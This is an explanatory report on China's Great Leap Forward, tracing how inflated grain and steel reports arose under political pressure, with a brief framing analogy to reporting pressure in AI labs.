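# The Great Leap Forward and AI labs: does pressure for fast progress produce false reports and fragile results?

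## What the Great Leap Forward was, and the claim it is used to support

The Great Leap Forward was a campaign from 1958 to about 1961 in which the leaders of the People's Republic of China tried to multiply the country's farm and industrial output rapidly. Mao Zedong, chairman of the Chinese Communist Party, devised it and was its main supporter. Officials across the country reported enormous successes, many of which had not happened, and the state based its plans on those reports. Grain output fell by 15 per cent in 1959 and another 16 per cent in 1960 (An, Li and Yang, 2001, *China's Great Leap*), and a famine killed tens of millions of people.

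People also use the Great Leap Forward (the Leap) as a warning to organisations in a hurry. Applied to AI companies, the warning is roughly that leaders who demand fast progress will receive reports of it whether or not it has happened, and will then build on those reports.

### From a remark in Moscow to a national target

In November 1957 communist leaders from around the world met in Moscow. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had promised that his country would overtake the United States within fifteen years, and Mao replied with a target for China. He stated it tentatively in the *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (1957): "in fifteen years we, too, possibly, will overtake England". He based the comparison on steel output. China had made 5.2 million tonnes that year, and he thought it could make 40 to 45 million in fifteen years' time. He got his figure for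 Britain, 30 million tonnes, by asking two British communists, John Gollan and Harry Pollitt, how their country was getting on, and he joked that Pollitt would be to blame if it was wrong.

The hedges did not last long. On 1 January 1958 an editorial in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called on China to catch up with Britain in fifteen years and with the United States in twenty to thirty. By May a Party congress had changed the target for Britain to "15 years or less", as Pantsov and Pivovarov (2024) recount in *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958*.

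An industrial target of this kind also placed demands on the farms, because China was poor and overwhelmingly rural, and most of the money for factories had to come from the peasants' surplus. Grain fed the new workers, and exports of farm goods paid for foreign machinery. An and colleagues cite figures showing that investment rose from 24.9 per cent of national income in 1957 to 43.8 per cent in 1959. About 41 million people, a fifth of the farm workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958, according to figures in Fan, Xiong and Zhou's *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (2016).

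### The humbling of the planners

Zhou Enlai, the premier, and Chen Yun, a senior economic planner, had favoured a slower pace. ChinaFile's *The Worst Man-Made Catastrophe, Ever* describes how Zhou and other planners reined in an overheating economy in 1956. Mao attacked them at a series of conferences in early 1958.

Mao's *Talks At The Nanning Conference* (1958) survive in a collection that Red Guards published in 1969. He asked those present to stop talking about opposition to "bold advances" and called the matter "a political problem". Some comrades, he said, had ended up only 50 metres away from the rightists. This was frightening to hear in January 1958, because the Party had branded half a million people or more as "rightists" in the Anti-Rightist Campaign the year before. The label ruined careers and sent many to labour camps, according to an overview from the Association for Asian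 Studies.

Zhou and Chen openly confessed to excessive caution. The political scientist Teiwes points out that Mao had approved the policies they apologised for. Criticism on this scale of such senior men had no precedent in the Party. Around the same time, Mao moved control of the economy from Zhou's State Council, the government's cabinet, to the Party Secretariat because he thought the council was too slow in pursuing growth, according to China Books Review (2026). By August Chen was vouching for a target of doubling steel output in one year.

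Pan Fusheng, the Party leader in Henan, lost his post after resisting the rapid merging of farms. Ke Qingshi, a loud supporter of Mao's line, rose to the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body. Fan and colleagues interpret these cases as a signal to everyone below that deviating from Mao's position had serious political consequences.

In late August 1958 the leadership endorsed the people's communes, which merged farm cooperatives into units of about 5,500 households, more than twenty times the earlier size. A commune ran farming, local industry, schooling and health care. Families ate in communal kitchens and left their children in communal nurseries, which freed more adults for work. According to a talk in the *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, the framework of communes covered the whole country by December, after only four months.

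| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1957 | Mao says in Moscow that China may overtake Britain in fifteen years |
| January–March 1958 | Mao attacks the cautious planners at Party conferences and issues new rules for setting targets |
| May 1958 | A Party congress adopts the policy of "more, faster, better"; Zhou and Chen criticise themselves |
| June 1958 | Communes begin to announce record harvests |
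| August 1958 | Leaders meeting at the resort of Beidaihe endorse the communes and double the year's steel target |
| July–August 1959 | Defence minister Peng Dehuai criticises the Leap at the Lushan conference and Mao purges him |
| 1960 | Deaths from famine reach their peak |
| 1961 | Beijing begins nationwide relief, imports grain and takes less from the villages |
| January–February 1962 | More than 7,000 officials meet in Beijing to discuss what went wrong; Mao criticises himself |

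### Targets went down, reports came up

Five levels matter for what follows. At the top stood the Centre, meaning the leadership in Beijing. Below it came the provinces, then the counties, the communes and finally the villages. (A prefecture often sat between province and county.)

- Targets: Centre → province → county → commune → village
- Reports: village → commune → county → province → Centre

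Targets tended to grow as they passed from the Centre to the localities, partly by design. In *Sixty Points On Working Methods* (1958), a draft he circulated to Party officials, Mao set out a system of overlapping plans. The Centre would publish one plan that it had to fulfil and keep private a more ambitious one that it only expected to fulfil. The localities had to fulfil the Centre's more ambitious plan, and were to add a still more ambitious one of their own. For steel, the leadership settled on a 1958 target of 6.2 million tonnes in January, then in March made that figure the minimum and added a second plan for 7 million.

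Suppose each level of government raised the target by a tenth before passing it down. A target of 100 at the Centre would become 110 for the province, 121 for the county, 133 for the commune and 146 for the village. Each increase is modest, but the village's target is 46% higher than Beijing's. In reality, some targets also skipped levels. Liu and Zhou (2017) found in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* that from 1958 the central government assigned grain-yield targets to most counties according to their location, and that all of these targets looked unrealistically high.

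The *Sixty Points* also told officials to compare province with province, county with county and commune with commune. These comparisons were based on the Centre's more ambitious plan, so a county that met its compulsory target could still look bad beside a neighbour that claimed to have beaten it.

Reports travelled back along the same chain, and Fan and colleagues locate the problem there. Officials compiled the figures on which their own careers depended. The Centre had no independent check, meaning a measurement by someone whose pay, rank or safety does not depend on the answer. The state had closed the private grain markets, so no price rise could signal a shortage. The press concentrated on success stories, and local officials stage-managed the leaders' inspection tours. Even the National Bureau of Statistics had no field offices of its own and relied on local bureaus, which answered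 to local leaders. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever agricultural figures pleased their provincial leaders, and to keep the genuine ones in case Beijing asked for them later. This is called information distortion, in which people with a stake in a fact change it as they pass it up a hierarchy.

False grain figures mattered because the state used them in procurement, its compulsory purchase of grain from the countryside. From 1953 the state was the only legal buyer. Peasants kept grain for food, seed and animal feed, paid a tax in grain and sold the rest at a fixed price. The state typically took nearly 30 per cent of the harvest, fed the cities with part of it, and sent some to other provinces or abroad. Between 1955 and 1957 it based each area's quota on past yields and froze it for three years. In 1958 it switched to the estimated harvest for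 the coming year, so an overestimate raised the quota. A village that harvests 100 tonnes and owes 30 per cent keeps 70 tonnes. If its officials expect or report 200 tonnes, it owes 60 and keeps 40.

The history is more complicated than that arithmetic. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) attribute the famine mainly to a procurement system that could not adjust to the current year's harvest. Fan and colleagues reply that the system had adjusted well enough in earlier years, when Beijing knew what was happening.

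### Three claims inside one comparison

People who hold up the Leap as a warning to AI companies are making three claims at once:

1. Pressure for speed causes overstatement.
2. Decisions based on overstatement produce waste and fragile results.
3. The same happens in AI labs.

Any of these could be true without the others. Pressure might produce inflated reports that do little damage, because the people at the top know about the inflation and allow for it. Fan and colleagues discuss an economic model by Canice Prendergast in which subordinates tell the boss what he wants to hear, the boss discounts it, and his decisions show no systematic bias. They suspect that Mao failed to discount enough because he wanted the figures to be true. Waste can also happen when reporting is honest. The Leap moved millions of farmers into industry as a matter of policy, and taking farmers off the land reduces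 harvests even if every report is accurate. Even a fully proven account of China in 1958 would leave open whether an AI lab in 2026 works in a similar way.

This report distinguishes overstatements, unverified claims and fragile results, because it is easy to mistake an unchecked claim for a false one. An overstatement is a report that claims more than was achieved, whether or not the reporter knows it. In December 1958, for example, Mao complained about officials who reported 50 catties of grain as 100 (a catty is half a kilogram). An unverified claim is a report that nobody independent of the reporter has checked. If a commune announces 100 catties from a plot and no outsider weighs the grain, the claim is unverified, but it may be true. A fragile result is an output or capability that fails outside the conditions in which it was reported. If a furnace produces a tonne of metal that cracks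 when a smith tries to make a ploughshare from it, the report of one tonne is accurate, but the result is fragile.

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They report much of their progress as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare models. A high score can be accurate even when the ability behind it is fragile. For example, a model might do well on a benchmark's programming problems but badly on a customer's code.

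### Political and competitive pressure

"Pressure" can mean political pressure or competitive pressure. Political pressure works through orders, careers and punishment. An official inflates the harvest figure because his superior wants a big number and can destroy him. Competitive pressure comes from rivals, investors and launch dates. It may lead a company to rush a product or overstate its results because a competitor is about to release something better.

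The difference matters because of who hears the report and what they can do with it. Provinces and communes competed during the Leap, but the Centre set up the contest and judged it, and a county that exposed its neighbour's false harvest figures would have called the whole campaign into question. A company's rivals have good reason to expose its false claims, and its customers can often try the product. But customers and investors cannot see what happens inside the company, and competition gives it a motive to tell them only the good news.

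Firms also have bosses, so the two pressures can mix. Fan and colleagues suggest a parallel with Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that collapsed in September 2008. Its chief executive, Richard Fuld, had fired two chief risk managers who disagreed with him. Fan and colleagues think the firings may have taught the remaining staff to go along with his bets on mortgages. They offer this as an anecdote, and it is weak evidence on its own, but it makes it hard to argue that fear of a superior is a problem only for dictatorships.

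The Great Leap Forward is famous because it went so badly wrong, and anyone who looks for more cases like it will find pressure and false reports together every time, because they chose the cases for having both. Testing whether pressure produces false reports therefore requires cases where the pressure was intense and the reports were accurate anyway. If such cases exist, pressure alone does not produce false reports, and the next question is what those programmes did differently. China's atomic bomb project is an especially useful comparison because it ran through the same years under many of the same leaders. Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme of 2020 to develop Covid-19 vaccines, allows a similar comparison in a country with private companies and an outside regulator.

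## The grain reports of 1958

In December 1958 the Party announced that China had grown 375 million tonnes of grain that year, twice as much as in 1957. The National Bureau of Statistics later checked and found that the harvest was 200 million tonnes, 175 million less than announced, according to Luo (2006), *一九五八年至一九六二年粮食产销的几个问题*, a history of grain output and sales from 1958 to 1962. That was still a good harvest, 2.5 per cent larger than the year before.

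### The record fields

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and people in China began using the word "satellite" for any astonishing feat of production. A grain sputnik was a spectacular and false claim of a record harvest. The first came from a cooperative named Satellite in Suiping county, Henan. On 8 June 1958 the *People's Daily* reported that the cooperative had harvested 2,105 jin of wheat per mu from a trial plot of five mu.

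A jin is another name for the catty, and a mu is about a fifteenth of a hectare. One jin per mu is 7.5 kilograms per hectare, so the Suiping claim of 2,105 jin per mu is 15.8 tonnes per hectare. (Fan and colleagues print 2,015 jin, or 15.1 tonnes, apparently by swapping two digits.) The world record for wheat at the time was 1,497 jin, or 11.2 tonnes, according to Lu (2008), in *“卫星”是如何上天的*, a study of the village officials behind the sputniks. The first claim was therefore 40 per cent above the world record.

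That record lasted four days, until the same cooperative announced 3,530 jin. From early June to mid-November, the *People's Daily* and Xinhua, the state news agency, together reported 39 farming sputniks. The selection below is from Lu's list of the best-known ones.

| Reported | Place | Crop | Jin per mu | Tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Suiping, Henan | Wheat | 2,105 | 16 |
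| 12 June | Suiping, Henan | Wheat | 3,530 | 26 |
| 12 July | Xiping, Henan | Wheat | 7,320 | 55 |
| 22 September | Qaidam basin, Qinghai | Wheat | 8,587 | 64 |
| 18 July | Minhou, Fujian | Rice | 5,806 | 44 |
| 31 July | Yingcheng, Hubei | Rice | 10,591 | 79 |
| 13 August | Macheng, Hubei | Rice | 36,957 | 277 |
| 5 September | Lian county, Guangdong | Rice | 60,437 | 453 |
| 18 September | Huanjiang, Guangxi | Rice | 130,435 | 978 |

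Ordinary fields yielded far less. Luo gives average yields for 1958 that work out at 0.9 tonnes per hectare for wheat and 2.6 for rice. Suiping claimed about 18 times the average wheat yield, and Lian county about 177 times the average rice yield. Chinese farms today, with modern seed and fertiliser, average roughly 6 tonnes per hectare for wheat and 7 for rice. Chinese breeders set a world record with hybrid rice in 2001 at 2,393 jin per mu, or 18 tonnes per hectare. Lian county's figure is 25 times that, equivalent to 45 kilograms of rice from every square metre.

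Even official targets had been modest a few months earlier. In Huaiyang, another Henan county, farmers averaged 290 jin of grain per mu in 1957. Li (2007) records in *淮陽縣「大躍進」運動研究* that the county's Party committee wanted 400 in 1958 and 800 by 1967, and that it thought this would take five years of desperate struggle.

The first Suiping claim was barely plausible to a distant reader, but nobody who had ever farmed could have believed the later one from Huanjiang. Each new claimant had to beat the last published number, so the numbers stopped reflecting actual harvests. Xu and Tian (2020), in *Is Lying Contagious?*, used newspaper archives to trace how these claims spread from county to county. They treat exaggeration as a kind of political invention that local officials adopted to show loyalty to their superiors, and they found that it spread mainly between counties that were close both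 geographically and politically. Because the study relies on newspapers, it covers the sputniks but not the unpublicized inflation in the official returns.

### How officials staged them

Lu finds two main tricks in the memoirs that participants wrote later. Officials had nearly ripe plants dug up from many fields and packed into one, or they weighed the same grain again and again.

For the Huanjiang record, villagers moved the crop from more than 18 mu into a plot of little more than one. At the county's usual yield of 685 jin per mu, that should have produced about 13,000 jin, a tenth of what the commune needed for the record. To make up the rest, carriers took grain off the scales, walked it round in a circle and brought it back to be weighed again, a dozen times or more.

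At Macheng, reporters wrote that the rice stood so thick that an egg would roll across the top without falling through, and a photographer took a picture of four children standing on the ears. In *全民大煉鋼鐵*, Cai (2010) remembers hearing the same egg story about Poyang county while he was an official in the Jiangxi countryside. His own village had improved its seed, manure and drainage and was hoping for 1,000 jin per mu, so he could hardly believe reports of tens of thousands. It turned out that people in Poyang had moved the rice, plant by plant, from several mu into one just before the harvest.

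The record-setters also had to explain how they had done it, and their explanations did further damage. They credited good seed, deep ploughing, close planting and heavy manuring, and other villages copied these methods. Some dug their fields to a depth of one metre, or even three, which buried the fertile topsoil under infertile soil. Many places were fertilizing their crops with dog-meat broth, and one prefecture in Yunnan killed 130,000 dogs. Ningxiang county in Hunan pulled down more than 115,000 rooms of housing to spread the old mud walls on the fields as fertilizer.

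### Who was pushing whom

The peasants doing the work knew the claims were false. In Xiaogan, Hubei, they had a rhyme about a cooperative boss who promised 1,100 jin per mu when nobody had heard of 1,000 in any dynasty since the Tang. Lu's account of the orders from above helps explain why their disbelief made no difference.

In Yunnan the provincial committee told its counties to struggle against waverers and doubters. It gave out "white flags", which stood for backward, bourgeois thinking, and an official who received one could be scolded or lose his post. The province gave a white flag to the whole prefecture of Dali, whose leaders promptly called in their county secretaries, set up contests between counties and handed out red, blue and white flags of their own. Another prefecture, Chuxiong, gave each county a quota of "sputniks", or record yields. On the same day it set up a committee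 to certify them, so the prefecture would be verifying the records it demanded.

Lower-level officials used cruder methods. A township in Yingcheng county, Hubei, wanted someone to grow a single sweet potato weighing 10,000 jin, or five tonnes. Its Party secretary called more than 150 village leaders to a meeting at six in the morning and asked for a volunteer. None of them thought it was possible, but they didn't dare say so. The meeting went on for 23 hours without food or rest, until a village secretary called Zhang gave in.

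In Linzhang county, Hebei, village officials had to report their yields at a mass meeting, where the approved answers were 400 jin ("past the Yellow River") and 800 jin ("across the Yangtze"). Some gave honest figures, and the county arrested the officials of four villages overnight.

This is very direct evidence of pressure, but it comes from local histories and recollections, which Lu did not sample in a way that shows how common such arrests were. Lu also thinks pressure from above is only part of the explanation. The revolution had replaced the old village leaders with poor men who owed their position to the Party, and superiors praised those willing to beat people for having "drive". Peasants had lost their land and tools to the collectives and no longer cared much what happened in the fields. The clans and local gentry who might once have resisted were gone.

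Zhang went home and drew up a plan to drain the village reservoir, fill it with crop stalks and manure, plant one sweet potato seedling in the middle and assign a hundred people to look after it. The villagers needed the water for their rice, so they sent his father and two uncles to tell him he was a fool, and he dropped the idea. Lu found very few other cases in which villagers stopped an attempt at a record crop.

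### What the provinces reported

The ordinary returns were a larger problem than the few faked fields, which could not have doubled a national harvest. Fan and colleagues compare the totals that 22 provinces reported for 1958 with later recalculations of what they grew, and all 22 had overstated their harvests.

| Province | Reported (million tonnes) | Actual (million tonnes) | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
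| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 307.8% |
| Yunnan | 17.0 | 5.4 | 214.8% |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 177.5% |
| Hebei | 22.5 | 8.4 | 168.6% |
| Anhui | 22.5 | 8.9 | 154.2% |
| Hubei | 22.5 | 9.9 | 128.0% |
| Jiangsu | 22.5 | 11.1 | 102.7% |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100.4% |
| Hunan | 45.0 | 24.6 | 83.3% |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13.4% |

Together, the 22 provinces reported 417 million tonnes and harvested 186 million, an overstatement of about 125 per cent. Half of them reported at least twice what they harvested. Jilin overstated its harvest the least, by 13 per cent. Fan and colleagues point out that its strength was heavy industry, so its officials had less to prove with grain. Some of Jilin's gap could even be ordinary error, since the "actual" figures are themselves estimates that officials made afterwards, but Shandong's overstatement was too large to explain that way.

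Hebei, Anhui, Hubei and Jiangsu all reported exactly 22.5 million tonnes, which is a round 45 billion jin. Their real harvests were between 8.4 and 11.1 million tonnes. Sichuan and Hunan both reported exactly twice as much, 90 billion jin. It looks as if officials started from a number they thought would be acceptable, because four provinces that weighed their grain would not all get the same total.

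### Why the statisticians did not catch it

China's local statistical bureaus were poorly placed to catch false reports because they answered to the leaders whose harvests they were counting. According to Fan and colleagues, Xue Muqiao, the country's chief statistician, recalled in his memoirs, published in 1996, that he had advised pleasing the provincial leaders and keeping the true figures back. He had little reason to invent a story that reflects badly on him. If it is true, he knew that the figures reaching him were unreliable and thought that better ones existed one level down.

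The bureaus also joined in the celebrations. On 31 December 1958, before the year had ended, Canton's bureau published an article in the city newspaper that called the year's economic growth "unparalleled in history". The Joint Publications Research Service, a US government translation service, published it in English as *Results of Canton 1958 Economic Plan* (1960).

Other kinds of checking were no more independent. In Bo county, Anhui, the province and prefecture pressed local leaders to launch sputniks for every crop, and sent people out to look for them. The county committee then had its departments compile an official book about the sputniks. It picked Liang, deputy director of the county government's office, as one of the book's reviewers, and he describes the process in *亳县农业“卫星”经验汇集官修记*.

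### Tan Zhenlin's discount

The leaders in Beijing knew that officials were exaggerating. On 16 November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, and Liao Luyan, the agriculture minister, sent the Centre a report on the harvest, which Luo quotes at length. They explained that the provinces had already cut the figures from their counties and prefectures by 10 to 30 per cent, which left 425 million tonnes. They considered this total fairly reliable after the cuts, since some places exaggerated but others hid grain. They wrote that the harvest could not be below 375 million tonnes and suggested publishing that figure. They also insisted that a few cases of false reporting must not be allowed to shake the overall estimate.

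Even their worst case was nearly double the actual harvest. If cuts of 10 to 30 per cent left 425 million tonnes, the counties and prefectures had originally reported between roughly 470 and 610 million. The provinces were right to cut these reports, but reaching the true figure of 200 million would have taken a cut of about 58 to 67 per cent.

A few weeks later, Mao complained about officials who reported 50 catties as 100. Halving the reported national total of 425 million gives about 212 million, within about 6 per cent of the real harvest. But Mao was complaining about particular officials, and there is no sign that anyone made the same correction to the total.

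Everyone who made these discounts also had a stake in the result. The provinces that trimmed the county figures were competing with one another, and Tan and Liao were reporting to Mao on his own campaign. The published figure is therefore weak evidence of what Mao privately believed. The Centre's later use of the harvest figures is better evidence, and Fan and colleagues conclude from it that the top leaders knew the figures were inflated but badly underestimated by how much.

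### Prendergast's yes men

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, set out to explain why a sensible firm might end up with employees who agree with the boss. The firm wants its workers to find things out, which takes effort. If nobody can measure the quality of their findings, the supervisor has to judge them against his own opinion. Paying workers on that judgement gives them a reason to put in the effort, but also to shift their answers towards what the supervisor already thinks.

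A worker who shades his report toward his supervisor's hunch need not fool the supervisor. As an invented example, suppose a harvest is really 200 and the supervisor's hunch is 300. The worker knows both numbers and reports the midpoint, 250. If the supervisor knows that the worker reports the midpoint, he can double the report and subtract his own hunch to get 200.

The worker has only a rough idea of what the boss thinks. Say he is equally likely to guess 280 or 320. He then reports either 240 or 260, and the boss, doing the same sum, arrives at 180 or 220. Both figures are wrong, but their average, 200, is right. Prendergast's supervisor is not systematically misled in this sense, because flattery makes his information less precise without pushing it in one direction.

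The loss of precision still harms the firm. Prendergast showed that the firm may be better off giving up incentive pay, so that its workers have no reason to shade their reports. But Ewerhart and Schmitz argue in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. Both theories are about pay, whereas in Linzhang the penalty for reporting an honest figure was arrest.

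### What has to go wrong

The boss in this example could be as wrong as Beijing was in 1958 only if one of the assumptions failed, most obviously the assumption that he knows how much weight his workers give his hunch. In the example the worker gave equal weight to the truth and to the boss's hunch. Suppose he becomes frightened, gives the hunch nine-tenths of the weight and reports 290. A boss who still assumes equal weights doubles that, subtracts 300 and concludes that the harvest is 280, which is 40 per cent too high even after his allowance for flattery. The provinces' cuts of 10 to 30 per cent look like this kind of mistake. They might have been about right for the exaggeration of an ordinary year, but the incentives had changed completely within a few months.

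If the worker is frightened enough, he ignores the truth and reports 300. He would report the same if the harvest were 150 or 250, so his superior can't recover the real figure by discounting the report. The four provinces with identical harvests may have been close to this point. A rational superior would then ignore the reports and rely on what he already knew, which in 1958 was the official 1957 figure of 185 million tonnes. Anyone in Beijing who guessed that the 1958 harvest was the same would have been wrong by less than a tenth.

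The model also assumes that the boss remembers that his subordinates' reports reflect his own opinion. During the Leap, expectations kept rising. In late August, after the leaders met at Beidaihe, Xinhua put the coming harvest at 300 to 350 million tonnes. By the end of September its figure was more than 350 million, and in November Tan and Liao put the harvest at 425 million. If leaders treat agreement as confirmation and raise their expectations, their subordinates have to match a higher number.

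Fan and colleagues attribute this failure to wishful thinking, and Bénabou's *Groupthink* offers a theory of how it spreads. In his model, people can choose to ignore bad news about their future because it is painful. Denial spreads from one person to others only when it makes things worse for them, because the truth then becomes more painful and they are more tempted to ignore it too. The theory fits the Leap well, but it is hard to test because the men involved left few honest records of what they believed at the time.

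They did have one measure that did not depend on anyone's estimate of a field, the amount of grain in the state's own warehouses. On 4 October 1958, six weeks before Tan and Liao wrote their report, the grain ministry told the Centre how much it had collected since July. According to Luo, the state had taken in 13.4 million tonnes, about 2.5 million less than in the same months of 1957, even though the harvest was supposed to double in 1958. Its stocks were down by 3.4 million tonnes, and they had fallen in 17 provinces and cities.

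The ministry's figures were at least a reason to doubt the announced total, though a shortfall in deliveries does not prove a small harvest. The Leap had pulled many people off the farms, and some of the crop rotted in the fields for lack of people to harvest it. Outsiders could later see the same contradiction. Time magazine set the announced 375 million tonnes beside the news that Beijing had just cut urban grain rations.

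Officials could also blame missing grain on concealment. Tan and Liao had already written that some places were hiding part of their crop. In Guangxi, where the 130,435-jin rice field was reported, the authorities based procurement on exaggerated harvest reports and could not collect the full amount. Wang (2019), in *廣西反瞞產運動的成因和影響*, recounts that they concluded the peasants had hidden the rest and went looking for it.

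## The steel campaign of 1958

Leaders who believed the false harvest reports thought China had solved its food problem and could spare workers from the fields to make steel. Most of the people they called on had never made iron.

### How the target doubled

China made 5.35 million tonnes of steel in 1957. By March 1958 the year's target stood at 6.2 million, or 7 million in the more ambitious plan. On 7 June the metallurgy ministry put the target at 8.2 million, and the state planners soon suggested 8.5 to 9 million. On 18 June Bo Yibo, who ran the State Economic Commission, agreed with Mao on 10 million. The next day Mao asked Wang Heshou, the metallurgy minister, why China could not simply double its output. Wang indicated that this would be difficult but said it should be all right, and the target became 11 million, a third higher than the ministry's figure twelve days earlier.

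At Beidaihe in August the leaders settled on a target of 10.7 million, exactly twice the 1957 output. All the newspapers published the decision on 1 September, when two-thirds of the year had gone, according to *Round the Week* (1959), a column in the official English-language magazine Peking Review. (*The Great Famine*, a later history, reports that by August Mao had persuaded the Politburo to accept 8.5 million, but the planners had already passed that figure in June.) Mao said he was worried that the country might miss the target, and Bo brought him the provincial secretaries in charge of steel, who guaranteed their shares one by one.

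The long-term goals grew even faster. In Moscow, Mao had thought China's annual steel output could reach 40 to 45 million tonnes in fifteen years. Seven months later, in the *Address by Mao Zedong to the Enlarged Meeting* (1958), he told the Party's military commission that it could reach 60 million in five years.

### What the engineers had recommended

Small ironworks were a sensible idea at first. In *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel*, the historian of metallurgy Donald Wagner (2011) describes how China needed steel to build railways and power lines, but the giant steelworks that Soviet advisers recommended could not run without them. Small plants could use local ore and sell to local customers.

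Engineers discussed such plants at a conference in June 1957. Many of them favoured furnaces of 30 to 50 cubic metres, compared with 1,500 to 3,000 for a modern furnace. They concluded that each plant should meet local needs and should not try to supply the nation. Even a furnace of less than 30 cubic metres would cost about 13,000 yuan, more than twenty years' pay for an industrial worker. Wagner gives these details in a companion essay, *The Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel, 1958–60*, and thinks the policy suited the conditions of the time.

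During the Anti-Rightist Campaign, the Party demoted or dismissed engineers and economists who had warned about the consequences of its decisions. In April 1958 the government announced 13,000 small works with a combined capacity of 20 million tonnes a year, or about 1,500 tonnes each. Officials reported 50,000 works by the end of July, 240,000 in August and 350,000 by the middle of September.

These claims are unverified, and Wagner finds it unclear how many of the works produced anything significant. The later works must have been far smaller than the April plan envisaged, because 350,000 works making 1,500 tonnes a year each would have produced about fifty times as much iron as China needed for its steel target.

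Technical objections had also become politically dangerous. In September 1959 the Party's journal *Red Flag* called the attitude to mass movements a fundamental question dividing Marxists from anti-Marxists, as Peking Review reported. An engineer who said that untrained peasants could not make steel could therefore be accused of opposing Marxism. Even the experts at the Anshan steelworks, China's largest enterprise, drew criticism. In his *Note On The "Charter Of The Anshan Iron And Steel Company"* (1960), Mao complained that people there had thought their plant was already modern, seen no need for a technical revolution and opposed vigorous mass movements.

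### Why a small furnace is hard to run

A blast furnace is a shaft that workers fill from the top with iron ore and fuel. They blow in air near the bottom to make the fuel burn hotter, and the hot gas removes oxygen from the ore. The iron absorbs carbon from the fuel, which lowers the iron's melting point, and runs out at the bottom as pig iron. Pig iron is too brittle to hammer into shape. A foundry can cast it into pots or simple tools, but a steelmaker has to burn out most of the carbon in a second process.

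In September 1958 Mao visited a small traditional works in Anhui and was greatly impressed. The operators judged how the furnace was running by its sounds, smells and colours, and Wagner stresses that they needed a long apprenticeship to learn this. If they misjudged the air or the ore, the furnace could cool until its contents set solid. Yet it probably looked like something anyone could build.

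People with this experience lived only where production had never stopped, in the poorest and most isolated parts of the country. Rewi Alley, a New Zealand journalist who visited some of these works, was proud to find that the poorest peasants made the best steel, and he probably saw a moral in it. Wagner's explanation is that remote villages had kept making their own iron because they could not easily buy any.

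Fuel was another difficulty. Charcoal contains very little sulphur, but making it uses up forests. Coal contains much more sulphur, and iron smelted with it absorbs some. When a smith reheats this iron, the sulphur compounds between the grains of metal melt and the piece cracks under the hammer. Large modern furnaces avoid most of the problem by burning coke, which is coal baked to drive off impurities, and by adding limestone, which helps remove sulphur from the iron. Small furnaces that burned coal usually produced high-sulphur iron. Foundries could still cast it, but nobody could turn it into usable steel.

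### Four kinds of furnace

Wagner complains that almost every historian of the Leap has confused four different technologies. The table follows his classification. Some of the sizes come from *The Development of Mainland China's Steel Industry Since 1958* (1961), which adds that the small modern furnaces, unlike the native ones, generally had steel plate around the lower part and more machinery for handling materials.

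| Type | Usual size | Results, according to Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Small modern furnaces | 6.5 cubic metres or more | A valuable addition to the big plants, but 13,000 works were far too many |
| Large traditional furnaces | Up to about 10 cubic metres | Met local needs and sent pig iron to larger steelworks, for example in Sichuan and Hunan |
| Very small traditional furnaces | About 0.4 cubic metres in Dabieshan, a mountain region | Could meet local needs in remote areas, but endangered the forests |
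| "Furnaces of the masses" | Mostly under 1 cubic metre | A massive failure that lasted a couple of months |

The last type is the backyard furnace. On 29 September Mao called for a mass campaign in a newspaper interview, and people with no experience began building furnaces out of mud and brick. Many melted household metal in them. Han Yuzhu, who was 76 when she spoke to the newspaper Shine for *From backyard smelter to modern industry*, remembered collecting her family's spare pots and pans and smashing a copper lock off their clothes chest with a stone. She did not want to lag behind the others. Melting down a good iron pot deprived the family of it and raised reported output without giving the country any new iron.

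By early December the official press had changed its tone. An article in *Peking Review* described the drive as a period of "popularization", in which the masses learned the technique, and said it was now time to merge the native furnaces into larger works. Wagner interprets this as a way to drop the campaign without admitting that it had failed.

Small works did better where people already knew how to make iron. At Fenghuangwo, a commune in Dabieshan, peasants built several hundred traditional furnaces and made 700 tonnes of pig iron and 100 tonnes of steel. In November 1958 the commune opened a small plant with converters, which turn pig iron into steel by blowing air through it, and rolling mills to shape the metal. The story comes from a propaganda magazine, but Wagner believes it because the technical details are clear and the region had a long history of making iron. It still warrants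 some caution because Fenghuangwo is in Macheng, the county that had just claimed 277 tonnes of rice per hectare.

### Was the steel useless?

In December 1958 the government celebrated passing its steel target, announcing output of 11.08 million tonnes. In August 1959 it removed from the plan's total the 3.08 million tonnes that people had made by native methods. The remaining 8 million tonnes was 50% more than 1957 output, well short of double.

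On 26 August 1959, Zhou Enlai reported that China had made 13.69 million tonnes of pig iron in 1958, including 9.5 million from modern plants (*Report on adjusting the major targets of the 1959 National economic plan*, 1959, quoted in Wagner). That leaves about 4.2 million tonnes from small furnaces. Zhou's total excluded another 4 to 5 million tonnes that was unsuitable for steelmaking and fit only for simple farm implements and tools.

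Total iron output was about 18 million tonnes, of which roughly a quarter was unfit for steelmaking. If all the unfit iron came from small furnaces, as seems likely, it made up about half of what they produced. This supports the demographer Peng (1987), who calls much of the backyard furnaces' iron and steel useless in *Demographic Consequences of the Great Leap Forward in China's Provinces*. But that description does not fit the whole year's output. On Zhou's figures, modern plants made just over half of the iron in 1958, even counting the unfit iron, although MacroPolo's history of the Chinese steel industry, *Leaping Backward and Reforming Forward* (2018), attributes most of the Leap's steel to unskilled workers in shoddy facilities.

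Zhou was defending the campaign just after Mao had purged a defence minister for criticising it, and nobody outside the government could check Zhou's numbers. Some of the metal he called "suitable for simple tools" may therefore have been worse than that. Wagner thinks the iron that lay rusting for years was probably left there more because of poor transport than poor quality. That may be true of some remote works, but Zhou's admission about the 4 to 5 million tonnes makes poor quality hard to dismiss as a cause.

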